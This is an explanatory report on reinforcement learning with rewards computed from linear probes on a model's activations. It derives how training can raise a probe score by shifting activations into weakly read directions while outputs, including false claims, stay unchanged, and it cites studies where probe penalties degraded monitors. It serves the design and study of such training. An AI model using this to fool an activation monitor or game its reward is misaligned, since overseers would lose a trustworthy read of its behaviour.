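# How training can raise a readout of a model's activations without changing what the model does

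## Rewards read from a model's own activations

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually comes from evaluating the model's text, either with a test that has a definite result, such as running code the model wrote, or with a human or machine judge. It can also be calculated from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model produces between input and output. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used rewards calculated from activations to train a model to make fewer false claims.

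A reward read from a model's own activations is attractive because it takes little compute. But training can sometimes raise the reward while the model keeps writing what it wrote before, because the reward and the output can depend on the activations in different ways.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each. The vector starts as the token's learned embedding, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as a channel that passes information between all layers. The width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

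Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. If h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

so the activation at any layer is the embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. To "write" to the stream is to add a vector to it. To "read" from it is to multiply it by a weight matrix, and a matrix of this kind passes on some directions strongly and others faintly or not at all. A single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions. One layer can therefore leave information in a direction that the next ten layers ignore and the eleventh picks up. The information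 stays there unless some layer actively removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into probabilities for the next token, and these probabilities are the model's output.

Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embeddings and the final matrix mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to store information. Those free dimensions are still in high demand, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

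### Linear probes and readouts

A linear probe tests whether one can recover some property of a text from the activations by very simple means. One picks a layer, runs the model on labelled texts, records h for each, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from h. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method as a tool for studying what the individual layers of a network do. For a yes-or-no property the fitted probe consists of a vector w, with one weight per dimension, and a constant b:

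s = w·h + b

A readout is any score calculated from the activations at one layer, called the readout layer. The usual readout is a linear probe, which scores an activation vector h using its dot product with a weight vector w. The dot product w·h grows as h moves in the direction of w. A logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score s into a probability. Instead of fitting w, some researchers use the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.

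Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to detect fabricated names, dates and citations. They had models write long answers to factual prompts, such as requests for biographies of famous people, and had a stronger model with web search label each name or date as supported or not. On long answers, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Uncertainty measures that use only the model's output reached at most 0.76 and 0.71 for the same two models.

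### Why take a reward from a probe

Checking the claims in a biography takes much more work than checking a sum. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work by Prasad and colleagues, uses this example. A person with the right expertise or a language model with web search has to look up each claim, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of these verdicts. If the verdict can already be read from the model's activations, one can do the checking once, fit a probe to the results, and use the probe from then on. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and estimated that the judge with web search would have cost $344,064. Their probes combine activations from several tokens, which makes them somewhat more complex than w·h, but the idea is the same.

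There is fair evidence that a model can represent a claim as false and make the claim anyway. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports models whose activations identify the correct answer while they often generate a wrong one. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B propose up to 256 corrections of a false claim, then chose among them, once by probe score and once by the grades from 1 to 10 that Gemma gave its own proposals. With 256 proposals, choosing by probe score did better by nearly 15 percentage points. Goodfire suggests some reasons for the gap, for instance that earlier training rewarded fluent, confident answers, or that the mechanism that checks facts is poorly connected to the output.

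It is less settled how well truth probes measure truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the wording of the statements could explain the results of an earlier set of truth probes. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations, a classifier that saw only the words scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama-2. But when probes trained on "larger than" statements were tested on "smaller than" statements, they scored 0.55 on the larger model and 0.07 on the smaller one, where their answers were almost always backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that such directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and depend strongly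 on the layer.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that these signals reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or not. Detection worked well on made-up claims with no link to stored knowledge (AUC 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama) and poorly on false claims that drew on real associations (0.48 to 0.69). A reward from such a probe would favour claims that resemble recall, including false ones.

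### The two ways a score can rise

Suppose now that the probe is a decent one. It gives high scores to true claims, and a model in training is writing a short biography. The model writes "born in 2002", which is wrong, and the probe's score on that phrase is −1.5, or an 18% probability that the claim is true. After some training the score for the birth date is +1.5, or 82%. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

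Training can raise the score by changing the text the model writes. The model gives the right year, or writes that it is unsure of the year, and the activations on the new words score higher because the words are better. Training can also raise the score while the model still writes "born in 2002", because the altered weights change the activation on the same words from h to h + δ, with w·δ = 3. The score rises by the same amount, but the biography still gives the wrong year.

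Both can happen at once, and a simple identity separates them. Write s(θ, x) for the score when a model with weights θ processes text x, and mark the weights and text after training with a prime:

s(θ′, x′) − s(θ, x) = [s(θ, x′) − s(θ, x)] + [s(θ′, x′) − s(θ, x′)]

Only the text changes in the first bracket, and only the weights change in the second. The second bracket is the representation drift, and measuring it requires a copy of the model from before training.

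Either term can be good or bad. New text can score well for poor reasons. For example, a model that leaves out every date makes no false claims about dates. Prasad and colleagues checked for this and counted 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so their model had not simply become vaguer. A shift in activations may also be useful. If later layers use δ, the model's next words change too, and it may go on to correct the year. The concern is a shift that changes the readout but not the output.

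### Why the readout and the output can disagree

A readout depends on one direction, w, which need not be among the directions that the later layers' weight matrices pass on. Fitting the probe selects w only to separate the labels, and the later layers were trained without reference to w.

For example, suppose a stream has three dimensions, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and later layers read only the first two. Suppose also that on ordinary text, both h₁ and h₃ are higher when a claim is true. A probe fitted to predict whether claims are true could then have weights w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). It puts weight on h₃ because h₃ predicts the label, regardless of whether later layers read it. If training then adds 3.75 to h₃ on every claim, true or false, the probe's score rises by 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 and the model's output doesn't change. Before this training, h₃ was informative because it was correlated with truth. Training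 on the score rewards higher values of h₃ whether or not the claim is true, which can break that correlation.

In a real model, later layers may read the convenient direction weakly instead of not at all, and w usually overlaps with directions that affect the output. How much the shift changes the output therefore has to be calculated for each model.

### Information that is present and information that is used

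The example rests on an old distinction in research on probes, between information that is present at a layer and information that the model uses. Information is present if a readout can recover it from the activations, and it is used if the model's output depends on it. High probe accuracy shows that information is present, but testing whether it is used requires changing the activations and observing the effect. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this gap to the procedure, because the probe is trained on the model's activations after the model has learned its task, and the original task plays no part in the probe's training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

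A probe can recover information from a model's activations even when that information doesn't help with the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, of a kind older than today's transformers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A probe could still recover the tense of new sentences from one encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same encoder was trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. With random vectors, accuracy fell to about 61%.

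To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers usually remove the probe's direction w from the activation h, replacing h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w, and check whether behaviour changes. If it changes, the model was using something in that direction, but if it does not, the test is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

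Interventions on recent language models suggest that probes often mix used and unused directions:

- *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B into many smaller features and ranks them twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features that scored high on both flipped the answer in up to 27% of cases, while deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6% and mostly disturbed the probe's own score.
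- In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes confined to directions with a large downstream effect kept a median accuracy of 90.4%, against 93.8% for ordinary probes. They were also much better at steering the model, that is, at changing its text when one adds the probe's direction to the activations.
- *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a reward-trained model from which a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly. Small additions along that readout's direction never once produced a truthful answer to a rival in 1,000 episodes at each dose.

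None of these experiments trained a model to raise the score, but Obeso and colleagues came closer. They trained small additions to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B together with the probe, and penalised any change in the model's output. The probe reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with about 0.85 for a probe on the unmodified model, and the output distribution hardly changed (its KL divergence, the standard measure of such a change, was 0.0046). So training can rearrange activations to suit a readout while barely changing behaviour. However, they were training the probe as well as the model, and their aim was to separate true from false. This is less likely to make the readout inaccurate than a reward that only has to go up.

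Training on a readout sometimes does change behaviour. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives models a task in which they can cheat by looking at a forbidden file, and uses a probe direction to penalise the cheating. The cheating rate fell to 0.004 or less in every penalised model. In some of them the original probe became less reliable as a monitor, though a newly fitted one still worked. Prasad and colleagues also changed behaviour, but they computed rewards on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model could not raise its reward just by shifting its own activations.

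### What a user has to find out

Anyone using a readout as a reward, or judging such a use, should first ask whether the training signal can reach the activations directly or acts only through the text. If it can reach them, the next question is how little the output has to change for a given rise in the score. The calculation that answers this holds for small shifts, so the effect of large ones has to be examined separately. The answers depend on the layer, so it matters where the readout is taken. They also depend on the width of the stream and on superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that partly overlap. Once training begins, it is also important to know how to tell whether the activations or the behaviour changed, and what keeps the shift small. A final question is how much of the case rests on experiments with trained models and how much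 on geometry alone.

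## Check whether the training signal reaches the activations

Each training step moves the weights θ along an estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. When the reward includes a readout's score, this gradient has two terms, because the score can rise through changes in the text the model writes or through changes in its activations for the same text. Training can push activations directly along the readout direction only if the code computes the second term.

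### The two terms of the gradient

Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and r(θ, x) the reward for that text. The expected reward is the sum of π(x) r(θ, x) over all texts. The product rule gives

∇E[r] = Σ r(θ, x) ∇π(x) + Σ π(x) ∇r(θ, x)

and since ∇π = π ∇log π, both sums are averages over the model's own texts:

∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π] + E[∇r]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for any parameter that affects both what a system samples and how it scores the sample. The paper calls the two terms the score function part and the pathwise part. In this report, E[r ∇log π] is the text term, because it makes highly rewarded texts more likely, and E[∇r] is the activation term, because it holds the text fixed and changes the activations that the readout scores. For a very small step, the activation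 term produces the representation drift defined earlier.

Estimating the text term requires only the reward's value, one number per answer, while the activation term requires the reward's derivative, which specifies how every scored activation should move. Schulman and colleagues note that estimates of the text term also tend to be noisier.

Suppose the model that writes a birth year writes the right one 10% of the time, with a score of +1.5, and a wrong one otherwise, with a score of −1.5. Let u be the log-odds of writing the right year, and let t be the length of a shift that the weights add to the activations on every text, along the unit vector w. The expected score rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.27 per unit of u and by 1 per unit of t. In a real network u and t have no common unit, so the ratio of these rates means little. But the gain per unit of u is close to zero when the model almost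 never writes the right year, and raising u alone can't lift the average score above +1.5, whereas the gain per unit of t stays at 1 however large t gets.

### Three designs

| Design | Text term | Activation term | Can a shift raise the reward for unchanged text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiate through the readout | Only if the code adds a policy gradient | Present | Yes, and the gradient points that way |
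| Score the model's own activations, update by policy gradient only | Present | Left out | Yes, but no gradient points that way |
| Score a frozen copy | Present | Zero | No |

A policy gradient is an update that estimates the text term alone.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) differentiates through the readout. At each step the model writes answers, probes score its activations for harmfulness, and backpropagation carries the probe loss into the weights. Backpropagation cannot pass through the choice of a token, and the loss contains no policy gradient, so the probe loss trains the model only through its activations. The model's behaviour can improve only if the changes to its activations or weights also alter what it writes. With fixed probes, the answers did not change enough. The probe loss fell to zero, but StrongREJECT, a measure of how harmful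 the answers are, stayed above 0.40 for every model. For comparison, removing the refusal behaviour of Llama 3 8B raised its score from 0.09 to 0.76 on a different set of prompts. The paper calls these probes "frozen", but only their weights are fixed. They read the model being trained, so training can still change the activations they score, which it could not do if they read a frozen copy of the model.

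Most reinforcement learning code leaves the activation term out by default. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the code converts each answer's reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group. The usual implementation, restated in *DRILL* (2026), treats the advantage as a constant when it differentiates. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) applies the same rule to rewards that depend on the model's own token probabilities. The code computes the scores with the current weights, detaches them (keeps the numbers and discards their derivatives), updates the model, and computes new scores with the new weights. The reward therefore still changes as the model changes, but no single update takes this into account.

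If a frozen copy of the model computes the reward, as in the work of Prasad and colleagues, θ affects the reward only through the text, so ∇r is exactly zero. This requires running a second set of weights during training.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried two of these routes on Gemma-3-1B. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as the activation term. 35% of answers were toxic, compared with 38% without the penalty, and the AUC of the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958. In the second, the unmodified model wrote five answers per prompt, a probe on its activations picked the best and the worst, and the model was then trained to prefer the best. All the scores were computed before training, as with a frozen copy. Toxic answers fell from 23%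 to 14%, and the training probe kept an AUC of 0.977. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the gradient through the probe let the model evade it directly. But the two runs also differed in their data and objective, and each had a single seed, so they support that explanation only weakly.

A formula in a paper may not show which terms a run contains, so the code itself needs checking. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects drop a term from the gradient of the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model's output close to that of a reference model. This gradient has the same two terms, because the model both writes the text and determines the probabilities in the penalty. The projects differentiate a sampled estimate of the penalty, which keeps only the pathwise term. For the simplest estimate, that term averages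 to zero, so the penalty adds noise and does not restrain the model at all. With a readout reward, the activation term is present if the reward still carries derivatives when it enters the loss.

### What the activation term does to the weights

Suppose a layer at or before the readout layer adds Wa + c to the residual stream, where a is the layer's internal activation, W its output matrix and c a bias. Ignore for now any layers between this one and the readout. The score then contains w·(Wa + c), and its derivatives are

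∂s/∂W = w aᵀ

∂s/∂c = w

Every column of the outer product w aᵀ is a multiple of w, so a gradient step of size η makes the layer add more of w to its output whenever it receives an input like a. On another input a′, the score rises by η‖w‖²(a·a′). The step in the bias raises the score by η‖w‖² on every input. Many recent models have no biases, but if the inputs share a large common component, a·a′ is positive for most pairs, so the step in the matrix can also raise the score on most inputs.

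Layers between the one being updated and the readout change the direction somewhat. The upstream gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to what the updated layer writes. It equals w plus whatever the intermediate layers contribute, because the residual stream carries the written vector unchanged to the readout. Layers after the readout get no gradient from the activation term, since their weights do not affect h. A logistic reward keeps the direction and multiplies the step by σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is 0.15 at s = −1.5. The harmfulness experiments above used a loss that becomes zero once the activation is past the probe's boundary by a set margin, so it gives no gradient beyond that point.

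In the earlier three-dimensional example, w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and later layers read only h₁ and h₂. With η = 0.1, each gradient step on the bias adds 0.1 to the score, so 30 steps raise it by 3. The activations shift by 3w = (1.8, 0, 2.4), which changes h₁. Gradient ascent on the readout alone therefore does not favour unread directions and may well change the output. The shift turns towards h₃ only when another part of training, such as a loss on the model's ordinary task or an effective KL penalty, counteracts the change in h₁.

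### Uniform shifts and shifts that differ between answers

A uniform shift adds the same δ to the activations on every text, and a bias is enough to produce it. If training maximises the average score directly, it rewards the shift in full, because the average rises by w·δ.

The gain disappears when training compares answers. If the objective is the difference between two scores, s₁ − s₂, its derivative with respect to the bias is w − w = 0, and its derivative with respect to the matrix is w(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ. Only a shift that depends on how the answers differ can raise this objective. The difference may be that one answer is true, or that one is longer or more formal.

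GRPO compares in a similar way. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) gives the usual formula for the advantage of answer j in a group:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose a group of four answers scores −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and +1.5, and only the last is true. The advantages are −0.58 for each false answer and +1.73 for the true one. Adding 3 to all four scores does not change the advantages. If 3 is added to the score of only one false answer, that answer and the true one each have an advantage of +1, and the other two each have −1. Training then makes that false answer more likely because its activations differ from those of the other answers in the group.

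Even without the group comparison, adding a constant to all rewards does not affect the text term on average, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own texts, as Schulman and colleagues show. But with a logistic reward, shifting every s by the same amount changes r by different amounts. Scores of −1.5 and +1.5 give rewards of 0.18 and 0.82, a gap of 0.64. If both scores rise by 3, the gap shrinks to 0.17. The answers keep their order, but if the code adds the readout to other rewards, the readout now has less influence on the total.

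### Indirect routes under a policy gradient

All the answers in a batch normally come from the same weights, so a policy gradient is based only on differences between texts. It contains no information about whether the same text would have scored higher under different weights.

For unread directions, this is exact. Let g be the derivative of log π with respect to the activation h at the readout layer, and let v be a direction that later layers do not read. Moving h along v leaves log π unchanged, so vᵀg = 0. For a layer that writes directly into the readout, the policy-gradient update to its matrix is proportional to r g aᵀ. Since vᵀg = 0, the update does not make that layer write more along v, however much v would raise the readout. In the three-dimensional example, the update adds nothing to the third row of W.

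The activations on fixed text can still move, because texts share weights. After one step on a text x with advantage A, the score on another text x′ changes by approximately

ηA ∇s(x′)·∇log π(x)

where both gradients are with respect to all the weights. The product is rarely zero. Earlier layers change the input a, and the existing matrix W passes the change on to many directions, including unread ones. If the weights that make true statements more likely also raise a truth readout, reinforcing true statements will lift the score on other texts, including false ones. This is generalisation from the rewarded tokens, and it can lower the score as easily as raise it.

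When the code computes the readout from the model being trained, an accidental rise in the readout can reinforce itself. For example, an update might raise the readout on answers in a confident tone. Those answers then receive higher rewards, so further updates make them more likely. If these updates also raise the readout on confident answers, the drift continues. Computing the readout from a frozen copy of the model breaks this loop because the reward for a given text never changes.

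The training signal can also reach the activations by two routes that are easy to overlook. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's update separately, which can add directions to the update that the gradient did not contain. And a researcher who picks the checkpoint or learning rate with the highest readout reward is comparing different weights, which brings back some of the selection that the policy gradient leaves out.

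There is little evidence on the indirect routes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a model before and after GRPO and finds that probe directions refitted afterwards have an average cosine of 0.44 with the originals (1 would mean no rotation). The activations hardly changed at layer 1 (cosine 0.99) but changed greatly at layer 28 (0.49). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* compares all three designs on the cheating task, using Qwen3.5-9B and 150 GRPO updates. Differentiating through the probe rotated the refitted direction most, to a cosine of 0.53. The direction also rotated in the other trained models, to between 0.65 and 0.75, even though no gradient passed through the probe. That ranking agrees with the two-term analysis, but it comes from one seed.

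Some of the apparent rotation may come from refitting alone. Wehner and Fritz fitted several toxicity probes to the same model on different samples and found that their directions had low cosine similarity. Refitting is unlikely to explain all of the rotation in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, because directions computed from average activations, without a fitted classifier, rotated just as far (0.45). A rotation also does not show that the score along the original w rose.

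### The geometry of real post-training updates

The same outer product appears in the gradient for any matrix that maps an input a to an output y. That gradient is the sum over tokens of δₜaₜᵀ, where δₜ here is the upstream gradient at token t. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, used this to study where post-training changes the weights. They compared seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with published fine-tuned versions, for a total of 14 pairs. For each weight change, they measured the share that fell in a chosen set of 50 directions and divided it by the share expected for a random orientation.

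Updates to the matrices that read from the stream to compute attention had 2.08 times the share expected by chance in the 50 strongest directions of the incoming activations. Updates to the matrices that write to the stream had only 1.10 times the share expected by chance in the 50 directions that the final matrix reads most strongly. At a width of 4,096, even a ratio of 2 amounts to only about 2.4% of the update's squared size.

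Directions outside the 50 strongest can still matter a good deal to the output. In another experiment, Ruscio and Thompson built a direction from the final matrix's vectors for certain target words, kept only the part outside the 50 strongest directions, and weakened that part in the write matrices of Pythia-410M. The log-probability of the target words fell by 1.3 to 1.5 nats, which made them about a quarter as likely. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary post-training writes mostly to directions that the output does not depend on.

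The upstream gradients at the write matrices were concentrated in a few directions. In OLMo-2-1B under supervised fine-tuning, 50 of 2,048 directions held 55 to 59% of their variance, though these directions barely overlapped with the ones the final matrix reads most strongly. Contributions from different tokens also largely cancelled. In the attention read matrices of Pythia-410M, the summed gradient had only 6 to 9% of the size it would have had if every token's contribution had pointed the same way. Adam then roughly halved the gradient's concentration in the main input directions.

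The activation term of a linear readout should look different. Next to the readout layer, every token has the same upstream gradient w, so the sum is w(Σaₜ)ᵀ and tokens can cancel only through their inputs. One would expect an unusually consistent push in a single direction. The measure that Ruscio and Thompson used can test for it, with the 50 directions replaced by the readout direction alone:

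d · ‖wᵀΔW‖² / (‖w‖² ‖ΔW‖²)

Here ΔW is the change in a write matrix over training, and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A random update gives a value of about 1, and a pure w aᵀ update gives d. A high value does not prove that the model evaded the readout, since useful changes can also lie along w. Ruscio and Thompson studied supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so their figures are not a direct baseline for reinforcement learning. That baseline would have to come from a comparison run without the readout reward.

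## Calculate the cheapest shift that raises the score

When training can change the activations, whether shifting them works better than improving the text depends partly on how much the output must change to raise the score by a given amount. For small shifts, a short formula gives the shift that achieves that rise with the least change to the output.

The main parts of the argument come from two papers on other problems. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, which replaces part of the activation on one input with the corresponding part from another. They pointed out that a direction can distinguish two inputs and still lie in the null space of every later component, so changing the activation along it leaves the predictions unchanged. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, looked for the least disruptive way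 to steer a model, and their solution is nearly the formula below. The application to a reward is derived from these results, and neither paper's experiments tested it.

### The cost of a small shift

A small shift δ at the readout layer changes the model's logits, the numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities, by about Jδ. If p is the vector of next-token probabilities before the shift, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

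KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The matrix F accounts for the softmax. Raising all logits equally doesn't change the output distribution, and changing the logit of a very unlikely token changes it only slightly. For example, if the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, raising the first logit by 0.5 produces a KL divergence from the original distribution of about ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.011 nats. The exact value is 0.0099.

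The sensitivity matrix G has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue gᵢ measures how strongly the later layers read that direction. A shift of length t along eigenvector i changes the model's output by ½gᵢt². A direction is unread if gᵢ is zero and weakly read if gᵢ is small but positive.

The activation at one token also reaches later tokens through attention, so a direction can have no effect on the next word but a large effect three words later. To judge a reward, one should sum the KL divergence over all later predictions, each of which adds its own JᵀFJ to G.

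### The minimisation

Let c be the desired rise in the score. The problem is to minimise

½ δᵀGδ + ½ λ‖δ‖² subject to w·δ = c

The first term is the change in output, and the second penalises long shifts. The number λ > 0 represents whatever makes large shifts hard to produce, such as weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) or a limited number of training steps. Without λ, a shift of any length along an unread direction would have no penalty.

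To solve the problem, subtract μ(w·δ − c) from the objective, where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to δ to zero:

(G + λI)δ = μw

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by (G + λI)⁻¹ gives δ = μ(G + λI)⁻¹w, and the condition w·δ = c then determines μ. The result is

δ* = c (G + λI)⁻¹w / (wᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹w)

The shift δ* changes the output least among all shifts that raise the score by c and are no longer than δ*. Choosing λ therefore indirectly sets how long a shift to allow. For a fixed λ, the length of δ* is proportional to c, and the change in output is proportional to c².

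The formula is easier to read in the eigenvectors of G. If wᵢ is the component of w along the eigenvector with eigenvalue gᵢ, then the shift along that eigenvector is proportional to wᵢ/(gᵢ + λ), and its contribution to the score is proportional to wᵢ²/(gᵢ + λ). A direction contributes a lot if the readout gives it a large weight and it has little effect on the later layers. When λ is much larger than every gᵢ, the differences between the eigenvalues hardly matter and δ* points nearly along w.

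### The read and unread parts of the readout

Any readout direction splits into two perpendicular parts, w = w_R + w_N, where w_N is the projection of w onto the unread directions. If w_N is not zero, take the shift

δ = c w_N/‖w_N‖²

The shift δ has length c/‖w_N‖. It raises the score by exactly c because w_R·w_N = 0, and it leaves the output unchanged to first order because Gδ = 0. In the earlier three-dimensional example, w_N was (0, 0, 0.8), so raising the score by 3 required a shift of length 3/0.8 = 3.75.

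Wang and colleagues assume that there is no such unread part. The assumption suits their problem because they start from a concept direction at the final layer and multiply by a Jacobian to carry it back to an earlier layer, so the result contains only directions that the later layers pass on. A probe fitted to activations can also contain directions that the later layers don't pass on. Wang and colleagues' exact solution uses a pseudoinverse of G, which ignores those directions, so applying it to an ordinary probe can overstate how much the model's output must change to raise the score.

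The unread part of h is easiest to see at the last layer of a network whose prediction is Wh, for a fixed matrix W. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) explains that the prediction, and therefore the training loss, depends only on the component of h in the row span of W. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 features therefore has at least 502 unread dimensions. A random readout fixed before training can still detect activity in these dimensions, but it may not find anything useful for the task.

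A language model probably has far fewer exactly unread directions. Its final matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, usually many more rows than the stream has dimensions, so it can read every direction. Earlier layers don't necessarily add unread directions, because a direction that one layer doesn't read remains in the stream for the next. Wang and colleagues prove that if the Jacobian of every later layer is invertible, G has exactly as many unread directions at an early layer as at the end. One known unread direction is the mean of the d numbers in the stream, which models such as GPT-2 subtract whenever a layer reads the stream.

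### An example in four dimensions

Suppose G is diagonal with entries (4, 1, 0.01, 0), so that the later layers read the first direction strongly, the third weakly and the fourth not at all. Let w = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which has length 1, and let c = 2. There are several ways to raise the score by 2:

| Shift | δ | Length | Change in output (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along w | (1.4, 1, 1, 0.2) | 2 | 4.43 |
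| Fourth direction only | (0, 0, 0, 20) | 20 | 0 |
| Third direction only | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 4 | 0.08 |
| Optimum for λ = 0.01 | (0.03, 0.07, 3.60, 1.44) | 3.9 | 0.07 |

The shortest shift that raises the score by 2 is along w. To second order, its effect on the model's behavior is ½(4 × 1.4² + 1 × 1² + 0.01 × 1²) = 4.43, mostly from the first direction. A shift along the fourth direction has no effect to this order, but w has so little weight there that the shift must be 2/0.1 = 20 long. A shift along the third direction needs a length of only 2/0.5 = 4, and its effect is ½ × 0.01 × 4² = 0.08.

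The optimal shift is proportional to (G + λI)⁻¹w = (0.7/4.01, 0.5/1.01, 0.5/0.02, 0.1/0.01) = (0.17, 0.50, 25, 10). The dot product of this vector with w is 13.87, so multiplying it by 2/13.87 gives the shift in the last row. This shift is slightly shorter than the one along the third direction alone and changes the output slightly less.

A KL divergence of 0.07 means that tokens drawn from the original model become 0.93 times as likely after the shift, on geometric average. At 4.43, they would become about 0.01 times as likely, although the quadratic approximation is unreliable for a change that large. The optimal shift is twice as long as the shift along w, but its KL divergence is about 64 times smaller.

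Varying λ shows when the unread direction becomes important:

| λ | Length of δ* | Change in output (nats) | Share of the rise from the weakly read direction | Share from the unread direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.24 | 52% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.14 | 84% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.07 | 90% | 7% |
| 0.001 | 6.6 | 0.04 | 69% | 30% |
| 0.0001 | 16.0 | 0.003 | 20% | 80% |

The unread direction contributes more than the weakly read one only when λ falls below about 0.0004, where the shift is already ten units long. At larger values of λ, nearly all of the reduction in the penalty comes from the weakly read direction, which still affects the later layers.

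An empty exact null space of G therefore does not show that the readout is safe. Even without the fourth direction, the score could rise by 2 with a change of 0.08 nats. The exact null space is also hard to measure reliably, because rounding errors and the choice of cutoff determine which small eigenvalues count as zero. The quantity wᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹w avoids the cutoff by giving more weight to directions that the later layers respond to less.

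The same situation arises in engineering models of physical systems. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) averages the outer product of the gradient with itself over many inputs, then uses the eigenvalues of the result to find which combinations of inputs matter. According to the paper, the smaller eigenvalues in many applications are nonzero but may be orders of magnitude smaller than the others.

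### Why a KL penalty on the output does not stop this

The usual KL penalty keeps the model's output close to that of a reference model. It constrains the activations only through the output, so it doesn't necessarily prevent them from moving far.

Consider a training run that includes the activation term. Let β be the weight of the KL penalty, and let κ be the resistance to long shifts from all other sources. For a shift on a given text, training then tries to maximise

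w·δ − ½β δᵀGδ − ½κ‖δ‖²

and the maximum is at δ = (βG + κI)⁻¹w. This has the same direction as δ* with λ = κ/β. Making the KL penalty ten times stronger is therefore the same, as far as the direction is concerned, as making λ ten times smaller. In the table above, that means moving down a row, towards the directions the output depends on least.

A stronger output penalty reduces the total rise in the score. With κ = 0.1 in the four-dimensional example, the score rises by 2.7 at β = 1, by 0.33 at β = 100 and by 0.13 at β = 1,000. But the unread direction contributes 0.01/κ = 0.1 at every β, so its share of the rise grows from 4% to 80%. If κ were 0.001, it would contribute 10, and no output penalty could reduce that.

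The output penalty also discourages the intended improvement. In the earlier example, the model writes the right birth year 10% of the time, and the score is +1.5 for the right year and −1.5 for a wrong one. Raising the probability of the right year to 90% raises the average score by 2.4 and changes the output by 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76 nats at that token. A shift along the third direction that raised the score by the same amount would change the output by 0.12 nats, about a fifteenth as much. The score after the penalty is therefore higher if the model shifts its activations and keeps the wrong year than if it corrects the year.

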